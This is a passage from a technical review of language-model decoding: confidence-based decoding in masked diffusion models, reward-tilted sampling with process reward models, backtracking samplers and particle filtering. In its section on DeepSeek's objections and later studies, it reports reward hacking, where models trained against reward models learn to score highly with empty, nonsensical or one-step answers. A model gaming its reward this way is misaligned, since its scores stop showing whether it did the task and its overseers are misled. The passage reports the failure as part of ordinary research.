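Switching from top probability to the margin added 8.7 points on Sudoku but made almost no difference on GSM8K. Decoding blocks from left to right helped much more on mathematics and programming but failed almost completely on Sudoku. Each step of written reasoning builds on the ones before it, while the best order for filling in a Sudoku differs from puzzle to puzzle.

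The best confidence score also depends on the model. Dream-7B solved 68.7% of GSM8K problems with the entropy rule, compared with 39.5% with top probability and 38.4% with the margin. A developer using confidence therefore still has to test which version works.

### Confidence in left-to-right models

A left-to-right model always fills the next position, so its confidence can affect only which token goes there. Greedy decoding and low temperatures favour likely tokens, which often helps when the user wants a single answer. One Codex model, for example, had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2.

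Sharpening each token separately can miss the most probable complete text. Fang and colleagues describe a more principled target, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescales the results. For α above 1, this favours texts that are likely as a whole. It is also a reward-tilted distribution, because

p(x)^α = p(x) × exp((α − 1) ln p(x))

Sampling from the model's distribution raised to the power α is reward-tilted sampling in which the reward is the text's own log-probability and the tilt strength β is α − 1. Karan and Du's sampler targets this distribution, and it improved on ordinary generation without using a reward model.

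### Voting with confidence

Another approach is to generate many complete answers and use confidence to choose among them. Kang and colleagues introduced a score called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The score at each position is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p), where V is the vocabulary size, p is a token's predicted probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. An answer's score is the average over its positions. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a score of 0.40, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93.

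In their mathematics tests, picking the answer with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote, because some wrong answers had very high scores. They therefore combined the two methods. The N answers are ranked by self-certainty, and the answer in place r adds (N − r + 1)^p votes to the total for its final result. Suppose four answers to the coat problem, from most to least certain, give £96, £100, £100 and £120. At p = 1 they add 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so £100 beats £96 by 5 to 4. At p = 2, £96 beats £100 by 16 to 13. Setting p to 0 gives an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p selects the most certain answer.

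Kang and colleagues report that this weighted vote consistently beat majority voting on reasoning tasks. Self-certainty alone also works for open-ended questions, where a majority vote is impossible because no two answers are the same.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced a related method called DeepConf. At each position, it averages the negative log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens. A high average means high confidence, because a dominant top token leaves little probability for the others. For k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an average of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

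An average over a long answer can hide one bad passage, so DeepConf also scores shorter stretches, typically of 2,048 tokens. It can score an answer by its least confident stretch, the least confident 10% of its stretches or its end. It then discards the answers with the lowest scores and weights the remaining votes by confidence. The table shows percentage accuracy with 512 answers per problem, each scored by its final 2,048 tokens. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

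| Model and test | One answer | Majority vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |

Keeping only the most confident tenth raised DeepSeek-8B's score by 14.3 points, the largest gain, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4 points on the same competition. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to overconfidence in wrong answers. Keeping 90% was safer but improved little on a majority vote. The 99.9% on AIME 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because the test has 30 problems and the gain over a majority vote is less than one of them.

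DeepConf can also save computation. It first generates 16 complete answers to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any new answer if its confidence over a stretch of tokens falls below that threshold. It also stops generating once 95% of the weighted votes agree. On AIME 2025, this cut the tokens that GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7%, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. The model still generated about 1.6 million tokens per problem.

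The length of an answer can affect this kind of score. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that an answer shorter than one stretch gets its average confidence as its score. A longer answer contains more stretches, and each extra stretch can lower the minimum but never raise it.

### When the surest token is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a token can be highly probable and still lead to a wrong answer. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tests this with addition, where the dependencies between digits are known exactly. In 5,437 + 1,568 = 7,005, the units produce a carry. The next two columns each sum to 9, so they pass the carry on, and the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. A network that uses only the nearest columns misses the carry and outputs 6.

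When adding random numbers, a network can usually predict a digit of the sum by checking only a few columns to its right. A column passes along a carry from its right only when its own digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that checks three columns therefore misses the source of the carry only once in a thousand cases, so it can learn to predict the digit with high confidence without following long chains of carries.

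Kim and No trained a small masked diffusion model to add 32-digit numbers. They compared confidence order with filling in the answer from right to left, as people do on paper. Both orders used the same network, with no correct digits given in advance. The model solved every test problem when it worked from right to left. In confidence order, it also solved all the ordinary additions, but it failed on 0.8% of those in which a carry could pass through at least 28 columns. When it filled in a wrong digit, typically 82% of those columns were still blank.

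The effect was larger in LLaDA-8B Base, a general-purpose model. On 200 additions with chains of 28 columns, the model failed 8.5% of the time when decoding in confidence order and never when decoding from right to left. The model could do these sums, so the errors came from the order. Such additions are extremely rare among random ones, so the result doesn't show how often the failure would affect ordinary use.

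Training a model to suit confidence-based decoding made the problem worse. One such method, PUMA, which trains the network on partial answers filled in confidence order, raised the failure rate on the longest chains from 0.8% to 9.2%, although right-to-left order still solved every problem. After training with PAPL, which gives more weight to tokens that the network already predicts well, the model solved only 2.6% of these additions in confidence order and 3.0% from right to left, so a better order no longer fixed the failures. Most of the methods that Kim and No tried for revising doubtful digits did not reliably correct the errors.

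Results on other tasks were mixed. In mazes with corridors of at least 60 cells, confidence order labelled the whole maze correctly 93% of the time, compared with 100% when the decoder eliminated dead ends first. With a minimum corridor length of 20 cells, confidence order did better, with 99.0% against 94.3%. In a game where the goal is to make a target number from four given ones, confidence order found a valid solution 53.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for random order and 49.7% for completing one equation at a time. In Sudoku, confidence order filled 62.9% of the blank cells correctly, compared with 56.5% for random order, but it did slightly worse than random order on the hardest 1% of puzzles, with 35.7% against 37.0%.

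Filling in tokens by confidence therefore often works better than using a random order, and sometimes better than using an order that seems more logical. It is least reliable when a token depends on distant blanks that the decoder hasn't filled yet. The orders that beat it in addition and in the longest mazes came from known solution methods, and such methods aren't available for most writing.

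## Whether errors in the step scores undo the benefit

Confidence-based decoding doesn't use a reward model, so errors in step scores can't affect it. Reward-tilted sampling depends on these scores, which are always somewhat inaccurate, and a long answer may need hundreds of them. Sceptics therefore expect small errors to compound from step to step until the guidance is useless.

Two examples by Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in the step scores can undo the benefit of the simplest kind of reward-tilted sampling. This decoder picks each next step at random, weighted by the step's base probability times its score, and never goes back. The same paper shows that a decoder that can go back avoids much of the damage.

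### A slight bias towards one letter

In the first example, the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, so the target is a random string of a's and b's, both equally likely. The PRM's scores are exact, except that it overrates every partial string ending in "a" by a small fraction ε.

With ε = 0.1, the decoder writes "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two extra a's, which is hard to notice because chance typically changes the count by five. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, while chance typically changes the count by 50. The excess grows in proportion to the length H, faster than the chance variation, which grows with √H.

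Total variation distance measures the effect. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the output and the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it is close to its maximum. For ε = 0.1, the distances are:

| Length of string | Average number of a's | Target average | Distance from target |
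|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 523.8 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

Each score is wrong by at most 10%, however long the string. The errors add up because the decoder compares only the options for the next letter, so it applies the same 10% bias at every position.

However, none of these strings contains a c, so they all still earn the full reward. The bias changes which correct answers the decoder produces but doesn't change how many of its answers are correct. This matters to someone who wants a representative variety of answers, but not to someone who needs only one solution to the coat problem.

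The errors don't grow with length, however, if the scores are exact values for some other reward. Scores that come from comparing two language models, as in RFG, have this property by construction. PRMs trained on rollouts generally lack it, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why scores from model comparisons seem to guide single steps better.

### A score that arrives one step late

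In the second example, the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. With a tilt strength of β = H, each 1 multiplies a string's weight by e, so the target contains 73% 1s. The PRM gives each partial string the correct score for that string without its last letter.

These scores are always within a factor of two of the true values, but they don't help the decoder choose the next letter. A late score doesn't depend on the newest letter, so a zero and a one always score the same. The decoder therefore reproduces the base model, with 50% ones. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.12 below the best possible value at every length.

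In the coat problem, a PRM might similarly give "Add 20% of £80" and "Divide £80 by 0.8" similar scores, and lower the score only after the first step has led to the answer £96. A decoder that never goes back can't then switch to the second step.

### Letting the decoder delete its last step

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a decoder called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with backtracking. It adapts a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling and approximate counting. VGB moves at random among partial answers, and each move either adds a step or deletes the last one. Let V̂ be the PRM's estimate of the expected exponentiated reward. From a partial answer z, the decoder chooses its move as follows:

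1. Give each possible next step a weight of p(step | z) × V̂(z plus the step).
2. Give deletion of the last step a weight of V̂(z).
3. Pick one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

The decoder cannot delete a step from an empty answer or add one to a complete answer. For complete answers, it uses the exact weight exp(βR) if the reward is available. The version in the proofs also does nothing in half of the rounds, for technical reasons.

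With the late scores, the decoder still can't determine which letter to add. But it deletes a zero 65% of the time and a one 41% of the time, because the score after the next letter shows whether the previous letter was good. With the biased scores, it deletes an "a" 51% of the time and a "b" 49% of the time, which cancels its tendency to write too many a's.

Errors in the scores of partial answers can slow the decoder down, but they don't change the distribution of complete answers it produces in the long run. In the long run, the decoder moves from a partial answer to any one-step extension as often as it moves back, at a frequency proportional to the extension's base probability times its score. A complete answer connects to only one shorter answer, so the decoder visits it in proportion to p(x) exp(βR(x)), which is the reward-tilted distribution.

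The price is a much longer run. With exact scores, adding and deleting have equal total weight, so the length of the answer rises and falls like a tally of coin flips. Such a tally takes about H² flips to move H steps from its starting point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final reward is exact, VGB comes as close as desired to the target in about

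H² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves, ignoring logarithms and constants. At that point, the chance of having a complete answer may be only about 1/H, so repeating the run until it yields one raises the cost to about H³. Making the decoder stay longer at complete answers brings this back to H². For an answer of 100 steps, that still means on the order of 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for a decoder that only moves forward.

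The guarantee is much weaker if the final reward is unknown and the scores are accurate only on average. The number of moves then grows with H⁵, and the theorem only limits how much rarer typical answers can be in the sampler's output than in the target. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1, 90% of the target's answers could each be up to 58,000 times too rare.

These results also require the errors to be small relative to the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can rely on a limit on the absolute error alone. An error of 0.01 hardly matters when the value is 0.8, but it can make a value of 0.001 look eleven times as high. Low values are common on hard problems, where guidance would help most. Ordinary training on rollouts penalises squared error, which is an absolute measure.

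### Bracket strings and Python tests

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of matched brackets, such as "[()]", using a small language model trained from scratch. The training strings were 32 characters long and used square brackets 80% of the time, so the model often failed to complete a string that began with many round ones. They gave the model a fixed opening of 16 round brackets and trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions.

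None of the many settings tested for best-of-N and rejection sampling, both applied to blocks of text, beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings. VGB used about as many calls to the base model as the largest of these settings, which drew 32 candidates per block.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB and step-level rejection sampling both used an exact check at the end, and only valid test cases were compared. VGB's distribution of test-case lengths was closer to the target, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for rejection sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and in the share of test cases that were distinct (37.4% and 37.0%).

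These experiments support the theory's main prediction, that backtracking gives a more representative sample of valid answers. They provide less evidence that it produces more correct answers, and checking brackets is much easier than judging a mathematical argument. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits largely require extra computation.

### Masking any position again

In a left-to-right model, VGB can correct a mistake in the third step of a 100-step answer only by deleting the 97 steps after it. A masked diffusion model can instead mask the faulty token and keep the rest. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) introduces MDM-VGB, which uses this ability. At each move, the decoder either fills a blank or masks any token it has already written, favouring moves that lead to a high score.

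The number of moves again grows with the square of the length. A direct extension of VGB's rule would take exponentially long, so the new weights include a correction for the number of blanks. Another version adds momentum, so the decoder tends to keep filling blanks or keep masking tokens instead of immediately undoing its last move. If the scores are accurate to within a fraction of about 1/n for a sequence of n tokens, momentum reduces the expected number of moves to the first complete sequence from about n² to about n.

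Jeon, Vuong and Tao compared these methods on Sudoku and three scientific design tasks, using as much computation as generating 16 complete sequences would take. Molecules and DNA counted as successes if they reached a score that only the best 5% of the base model's outputs reach. Proteins counted if they closely reproduced a required structure. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
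|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best of 16 complete sequences | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Reward guidance without remasking | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| MDM-VGB | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

The results in the third row support the sceptics, since guidance without remasking solved fewer Sudokus than the base model alone and did worse than best-of-16 on every task. The Sudoku score only checked whether the grid already broke a rule, so it gave the highest score to many grids that could no longer be solved. Plain MDM-VGB, which adds remasking but not momentum, still solved slightly fewer Sudokus than the base model and beat best-of-16 only on molecules. With momentum, it had the highest success rate on all four tasks.

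The advantage of masking any position was clearest when the decoder had to repair an invalid string of brackets. MDM-VGB succeeded 99.4% of the time, using about 30 moves on average. The left-to-right version succeeded 25.6% of the time, or 80.9% with momentum.

### What particle filtering can guarantee

Particle filtering doesn't delete steps, but it can drop a partial answer that has gone wrong and copy a better one. Golowich and colleagues prove a limit on its error. Let N be the number of particles, H the number of steps and C the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true value. Let D_h be the chi-squared divergence at step h, which measures how much the PRM's errors distort the mix of partial answers. The total variation distance between the output and the target is then at most

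√(C/N) × (H + √D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_{H−1})

More particles therefore reduce the error, while longer answers and less accurate scores can increase it.

The divergence D_h is the average ratio of score to true value, multiplied by the average inverse ratio, minus 1, with both averages taken over the target's partial answers. A PRM that doubles every value has a divergence of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, because resampling depends only on relative scores. A PRM that doubles half of the values and halves the rest has a divergence of 1.25 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.56.

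For an answer of 18 steps with C = 2, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires 64,800 particles with a perfect PRM and about 189,000 with the PRM that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even errors this large only about triple the requirement. Both numbers far exceed the 32 particles used in typical experiments. With 32 particles and a perfect PRM, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.5, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1.

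The required number of particles grows with H², as does the number of moves VGB makes. But particle filtering can extend all the particles at once, so it needs only H rounds, whereas VGB has to make its moves one after another.

Part of this requirement has nothing to do with errors in the PRM. Even a perfect PRM can need a number of particles that grows with √H, because the particles compete for a fixed number of places in each round, so how many copies one gets depends on how good the others happen to be. Combining particle filtering with rejection sampling removes this interference, and the limit on the distance becomes

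(√D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_H) / √N

which is zero for a perfect PRM, even with a single particle.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect PRM, any method that chooses which partial answers to keep without using later scores needs more particles as the number of steps, H, grows. The minimum in their proof is about ln H / (4 ln ln H), which is below 2 even for a million steps, so the proof doesn't rule out good results at practical lengths.

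### Why a less accurate PRM can give more right answers

If the theory describes practice, a more accurate PRM should bring the output closer to the target. Golowich and colleagues confirmed this with a small Qwen3 model that wrote story openings. They created 50 sets of scores that wrongly favoured another style, such as that of a news article, and ran particle filtering with 32 particles on each set. The more the scores distorted the distribution, the further the output was from the target.

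Mathematics gave a different result. In the MATH-500 test with exaggerated score differences, the version of the PRM closest to the true values often didn't produce the most correct answers.

For example, suppose 90% of the right answers to a problem use algebra and 10% use a diagram. One PRM scores right algebraic answers at 1, right diagram answers at 0.001 and wrong answers at 0. Its divergence is about 90 because it almost eliminates a method that should appear in a tenth of the answers, yet every answer sampled using its scores is right. Another PRM scores all right answers at 1 and all wrong ones at 0.5. If the base model is right 38% of the time, this PRM's divergence is only 0.82, but 45% of the answers sampled using its scores are wrong.

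The divergence therefore penalises a PRM for losing variety as well as for keeping wrong answers. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a measure of success other than closeness to the whole target distribution. Their result doesn't show that a better-trained PRM is useless for mathematics, because they varied the sharpness of one PRM's scores rather than comparing different PRMs. In the story tests, the divergences were far larger than the number of particles, so the theory gave no guarantee, but the scores still helped.

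### Strong tilting and faulty rewards

Random errors partly average out over many answers. A strong tilt does more damage than a weak one because it concentrates sampling on the answers the reward model overrates most.

The decoding algorithm limits how much a flawed PRM can raise the probability of a bad answer. Choosing the best of N complete answers can make any one answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. With N = 32, nonsense that the base model would write once in a million attempts appears at most 32 times in a million. Choosing the best of 32 candidates at every step can multiply an answer's probability by up to 32 each time, or by up to about 10²⁷ over 18 steps. This worst case is unlikely, but a search over steps still gives a flawed PRM more influence than a single choice at the end.

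Lowering β limits the damage but also gives up some of the benefit of a good reward. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) adjust the base model's temperature as well. Their target is proportional to

p(x)^α × exp(βR(x))

where α is the inverse of the temperature. A larger α gives more weight to answers in which the base model is confident, so the decoder combines confidence with reward.

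Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, but the reward model scores the wrong one higher by 1. With α = 1 and β = 1, the probability of the right answer falls to 36%. At β = 5, it falls to 1%. Raising α to 3 with β at 1 brings it back to 55%. Raising α would do harm if the base model were confident in the wrong answer, so α and β need values that suit both models.

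Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino chose these values using 200 questions with known answers, then tested them on 4,041 others, all from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test with images. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time with ordinary sampling and 66.1% with greedy decoding. They paired it with an artificial reward model whose error rate they could control.

Following the reward alone made the decoder exactly as accurate as the reward model, however bad that was. The calibrated combination generally did better than either model alone. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, the best β was negative, so a high score counted as evidence against an answer. When β was not allowed to be negative, it fell to zero and accuracy returned to roughly that of the base model.

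The calibration has to use questions with reliable answers, and it may need to be repeated when the task changes. The test was also easier than steering a long answer because each response was a single letter, so the decoder could sample from the target exactly and the score applied to the whole response.

A second experiment used longer answers to GSM8K, but instead of a PRM's scores it used the average log-probabilities that four language models assigned to each complete answer. The calibrated combination tended to beat best-of-N with three weaker base models. With the strongest, which was already right 81.5% of the time, all the methods did about equally well.

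### DeepSeek's objections

The best-known case against PRMs is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The researchers avoided trained reward models, including PRMs, for reasoning tasks because they had found that, in large-scale training, the language model can learn to raise its score without doing the task better, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model in response would have taken more computation and complicated the process. They instead used fixed rules that checked final answers and formatting, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

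The DeepSeek team also objected that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. Later work has reduced both problems in some areas, for example by treating functions as steps in programs and by filtering rollout labels with a second model.

All these objections arose from training, and the team accepted that a PRM can help to rank finished answers or guide a search. It found the benefit small compared with the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* is therefore weak evidence against using PRMs at inference time. The team also used reward models to train for helpfulness and safety, but applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

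Later studies have confirmed that the main objection holds for training. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's score kept rising during training while the agents' success rate peaked and then fell. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained models on AIME problems using PRM scores alone. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct.

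*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates PRMs as easier to exploit than outcome reward models. It assumes that outcome scores are based on checks against known answers, an advantage that a reward model lacks when the answer is unknown.

These failures don't carry over directly to decoding. Training changes the model's weights over many updates, until it readily produces text the original model would almost never have written. A decoder with a few dozen candidates can use only what the unchanged base model proposes. The training results are most relevant to decoders that choose the highest-scoring of many candidates at every step.

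Better PRMs have delayed reward hacking without preventing it. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a model trained against a conventional PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly. A model trained against the unsupervised PRM began reward hacking much later and stayed closer to its starting point, but it eventually learned to write a single step and stop.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes similar failures and supplements the PRM's scores with checks of the final answer. The checks helped, but training still collapsed after 365 steps in a run that gave the PRM's scores double weight. VGB relies on the same kind of check during decoding, since its strongest guarantee requires an exact reward for the complete answer.

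## Whether confidence-based decoding suppresses exploration, and why

Confidence-based decoding avoids the errors of a reward model, but it can make repeated attempts at the same problem too similar. This matters when generating many answers in the hope that one is right, and in reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce right answers that the model produces. Several teams have found this similarity in masked diffusion models that use low-confidence remasking (LCR), which samples a token for every blank and keeps only the most probable of these tokens. They disagree about whether the cause is the order in which LCR fills the blanks or the way it discards unlikely tokens.

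### Ahead on one attempt, behind on many

A masked diffusion model can write from left to right if the decoder always fills the leftmost blank. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, used this method to compare decoding orders on the same network, the instruction-trained version of LLaDA. Each answer had up to 256 tokens, filled one at a time at a temperature of 0.6. LCR could choose any blank within a block of 32 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

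| Attempts | Order | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LCR | 78.6 | 30.4 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Left to right | 78.0 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| 1 | Random | 43.3 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 128 | LCR | 97.0 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 128 | Left to right | 99.0 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| 128 | Random | 97.5 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 64.9 |

LCR did better than left-to-right order on all four tests with one attempt, but worse on all of them with 128 attempts, by 2 points on GSM8K and 16 on HumanEval. Dream and a later version of LLaDA showed a similar pattern.

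LCR rarely solved problems that left-to-right order missed, so it probably adds little as a complement. With 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, left-to-right order solved 35 problems that LCR never solved, while LCR solved only one that left-to-right order never solved. Larger blocks, which give LCR more freedom, lowered its pass@k further. Higher temperatures helped, but LCR's best setting still trailed the best left-to-right setting.

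### Decisions that the decoder puts off

Ni and colleagues attribute the reduced exploration to the order in which LCR fills in tokens. They found that LCR tends to postpone words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", which are often hard to predict because the argument could go in several directions at that point. A left-to-right decoder has to choose a direction before it writes what follows. LCR first fills in easier tokens further on, and by the time it returns to the connecting word, the surrounding text has largely determined the choice. The entropy of the model's predictions for these words was much lower when LCR filled them in than when the left-to-right decoder did.

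They therefore recommend generating answers from left to right during reinforcement learning. Training LLaDA this way raised its GSM8K accuracy from 78.6% to 89.1%, whereas training with a fixed random order raised it only to 82.2%. The model trained left to right could still generate several tokens at once at inference.

However, low entropy at the connecting words doesn't by itself show that the answers are less varied. Suppose a model considers "So … yes" and "But … no" equally likely. If it decodes from left to right, the entropy is 0.69 nats at the connecting word and zero at the verdict, which the connecting word determines. If it fills in the verdict first, these values are reversed. Half of the answers are "yes" in both cases.

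The same holds for longer texts. If the network's predictions are consistent and the decoder samples from them faithfully, the entropies add up to the same total in every order, so postponing a decision only moves the uncertainty to other tokens. The decoder can reduce variety only by distorting the probabilities when it fills in the earlier tokens, or by choosing an order in which an imperfect network predicts less varied text.

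### A limit on the number of choices

Fang and colleagues give a more general reason to expect less variety. Their limit on perplexity, which explains why confident decoding produces consistent text, also limits entropy. If a decoder fills a blank only when some token has a probability of at least 95%, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the effective number of choices per token is at most about 2.1. A stricter threshold lowers this limit and makes the text more predictable, so on this account confident decoding improves quality but reduces exploration.

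A limit of 2.1 effective choices per token still allows the equivalent of about 10⁸² equally likely answers over 256 tokens. Real predictions usually allow much less variety. If the other 5% of the probability all goes to a single alternative, for example, the effective number of choices is 1.2. The proof therefore gives an upper limit on variety, but it can't show how far below that limit a decoder will be or how many of the lost answers were correct.

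The proof also doesn't cover LCR, which doesn't require a near-certain blank. The proof assumes that the decoder samples from the chosen blank's full distribution, whereas LCR samples tokens first and then uses them to choose which one to keep.

### Unlikely tokens that never survive

Jeon and colleagues argue that this last step causes most of the loss. They compare LCR with top-probability position selection (TPP), which chooses the blank with the most confident prediction first and keeps whatever token it samples there.

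In their simplest example, a text has 128 blanks and a vocabulary of 20 tokens. In every blank, one token has a probability of 0.1 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.9 equally. TPP picks a blank and samples from it, so the first token it writes is one of the 19 less likely ones with probability 0.9. LCR samples all 128 blanks and keeps the most probable result. A less likely token survives only if none of the 128 samples is the likeliest token, which has a probability of

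0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0000014

The chance that LCR keeps a less likely token rises as the number of blanks falls, and reaches 0.9 for the last blank. Over the whole text, LCR writes about 9 less likely tokens on average, however long the text is, compared with 115 for TPP. Raising the temperature hardly helps. Even if all 20 tokens were equally likely to be sampled, LCR would keep one of the 19 originally less likely tokens in the first round only 0.14% of the time.

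Another example is closer to a problem with several distinct solutions. The model can write ten answers of 128 tokens each. No two answers have the same token in any position, so the first token determines the rest. The most likely answer has a probability of 20%, and the other nine share the other 80%. TPP produces one of those nine 80% of the time, while LCR does so about four times in ten trillion.

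These examples are extreme because the predictions for every blank are equally uncertain. The effect was still large in LLaDA. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.2, TPP wrote a token other than the most likely one in 36–38% of cases, depending on the block length, and LCR did so in about 1%. LCR sampled many unlikely tokens at this temperature but discarded nearly all of them. Most of those it kept came at the end of a block, when only two or three blanks remained.

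LCR's answers still differ between attempts, mainly because the random samples change the order in which it fills the blanks. A different order gives the network different context for later predictions. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, attempts whose orders differed more also produced texts that differed more, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.96.

Replacing LCR with TPP helps separate the two explanations. Both rules fill the confident blanks first, so both can delay uncertain words, but TPP doesn't discard unlikely tokens. If the delay were the main cause, TPP should also fall behind left-to-right order. Jeon and colleagues tested this on the same four benchmarks, with two versions of LLaDA and up to 64 attempts per problem. TPP roughly matched the pass@k of left-to-right order, while LCR's was much lower.

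### Where the findings conflict

Most of the earlier results fit either explanation. Larger blocks let LCR defer more tokens, but they also add more competing samples, so an unlikely token is less likely to be kept. LCR's need for high temperatures would be expected if it discards most of the variety that temperature adds.

Results from Fang and colleagues support the explanation based on discarded tokens. The researchers also tested a rule that chooses which blank to fill by lowest entropy. Entropy depends on the whole distribution rather than on the sampled token, so this rule doesn't filter sampled tokens. With 16 attempts per problem, LLaDA solved 60.6% of MATH-500 problems using the entropy rule and 46.5% using LCR. With one attempt, it solved 29.4% using the entropy rule and 34.9% using LCR, so LCR's near-greedy choices seem to help when the user wants only one answer.

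The two teams' results conflict on how much of the gap remains without the filter. Ni and colleagues also tried the entropy and margin rules on HumanEval, and neither rule discards unlikely tokens. Both had a higher pass@k than LCR but a lower one than left-to-right order. This is hard to reconcile with Jeon and colleagues' finding that TPP closes the gap, because both teams used the same model, temperature and block length. The margin and entropy rules may differ from TPP in ways that matter, or a small gap may appear only beyond 64 attempts, where Jeon's team stopped. A single experiment with all of these rules and several hundred attempts could settle the matter.

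For now, the filter looks like the main cause, because removing it recovers most of the lost pass@k in all three sets of tests. Order may explain the rest. It also affects the quality of the text, and varied answers help only if they have a reasonable chance of being right. Random order neither discards unlikely tokens nor systematically postpones uncertain ones, yet it solved fewer HumanEval problems than LCR even with 128 attempts. It often fills a blank before there is any useful text nearby, and many of its answers contained broken formulas.

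### Starting with the most uncertain blank

If flexible order isn't the main problem, a decoder can use it to explore more. Jeon and colleagues propose Entropy-Guided Initialization, which changes only the first step of TPP. The decoder finds the blank with the highest entropy, samples a token there at a temperature of 0.9, and then continues with TPP at 0.6. Each attempt therefore starts where the model's prediction is very uncertain, and the rest of the answer has to fit the token sampled there.

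The method gave a higher pass@k than either TPP or left-to-right order. The clearest gain was on the HumanEval problems that greedy decoding fails to solve, where it solved 69.7% with 64 attempts, compared with 54.5% for left-to-right order. On GSM8K, its lead over left-to-right order was smaller with 64 attempts (94.0% to 93.0%) than with eight (80.4% to 74.8%).

The higher temperature in the first step doesn't explain the gain, because raising the first token's temperature by the same amount in left-to-right decoding hardly changed pass@k. A left-to-right decoder has to start with the first word of the answer, which may be fairly predictable, so a higher temperature there adds little variety.

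The benefit carried over to training. The team trained LLaDA with three reinforcement learning methods on four tasks, generating the practice answers either left to right or with Entropy-Guided Initialization. Entropy-Guided Initialization led to higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The reported accuracies come from whichever of ten checkpoints scored best on the test questions, which inflates the results for both decoders.

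This result partly supports Ni and colleagues. Making an uncertain choice early, while many answers are still possible, seems to help exploration, but this doesn't require left-to-right decoding.

### Sharpening whole texts instead of single tokens

TPP and Entropy-Guided Initialization make the attempts more varied. Fang and colleagues try to improve single answers at the same time, by changing the distribution that the decoder aims for. They measure quality by the average log-probability of the complete answers under the base model p, and exploration by the entropy H of the decoder's distribution q. Their objective is

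α E_q[ln p] + H(q)

The best q is p(x)^α, rescaled to sum to 1. Karan and Du's sampler targets this distribution, which is reward-tilted, with the text's own log-probability as the reward and a tilt strength β of α − 1. The method needs no reward model, but it works only to the extent that the base model gives right answers higher probability than wrong ones.

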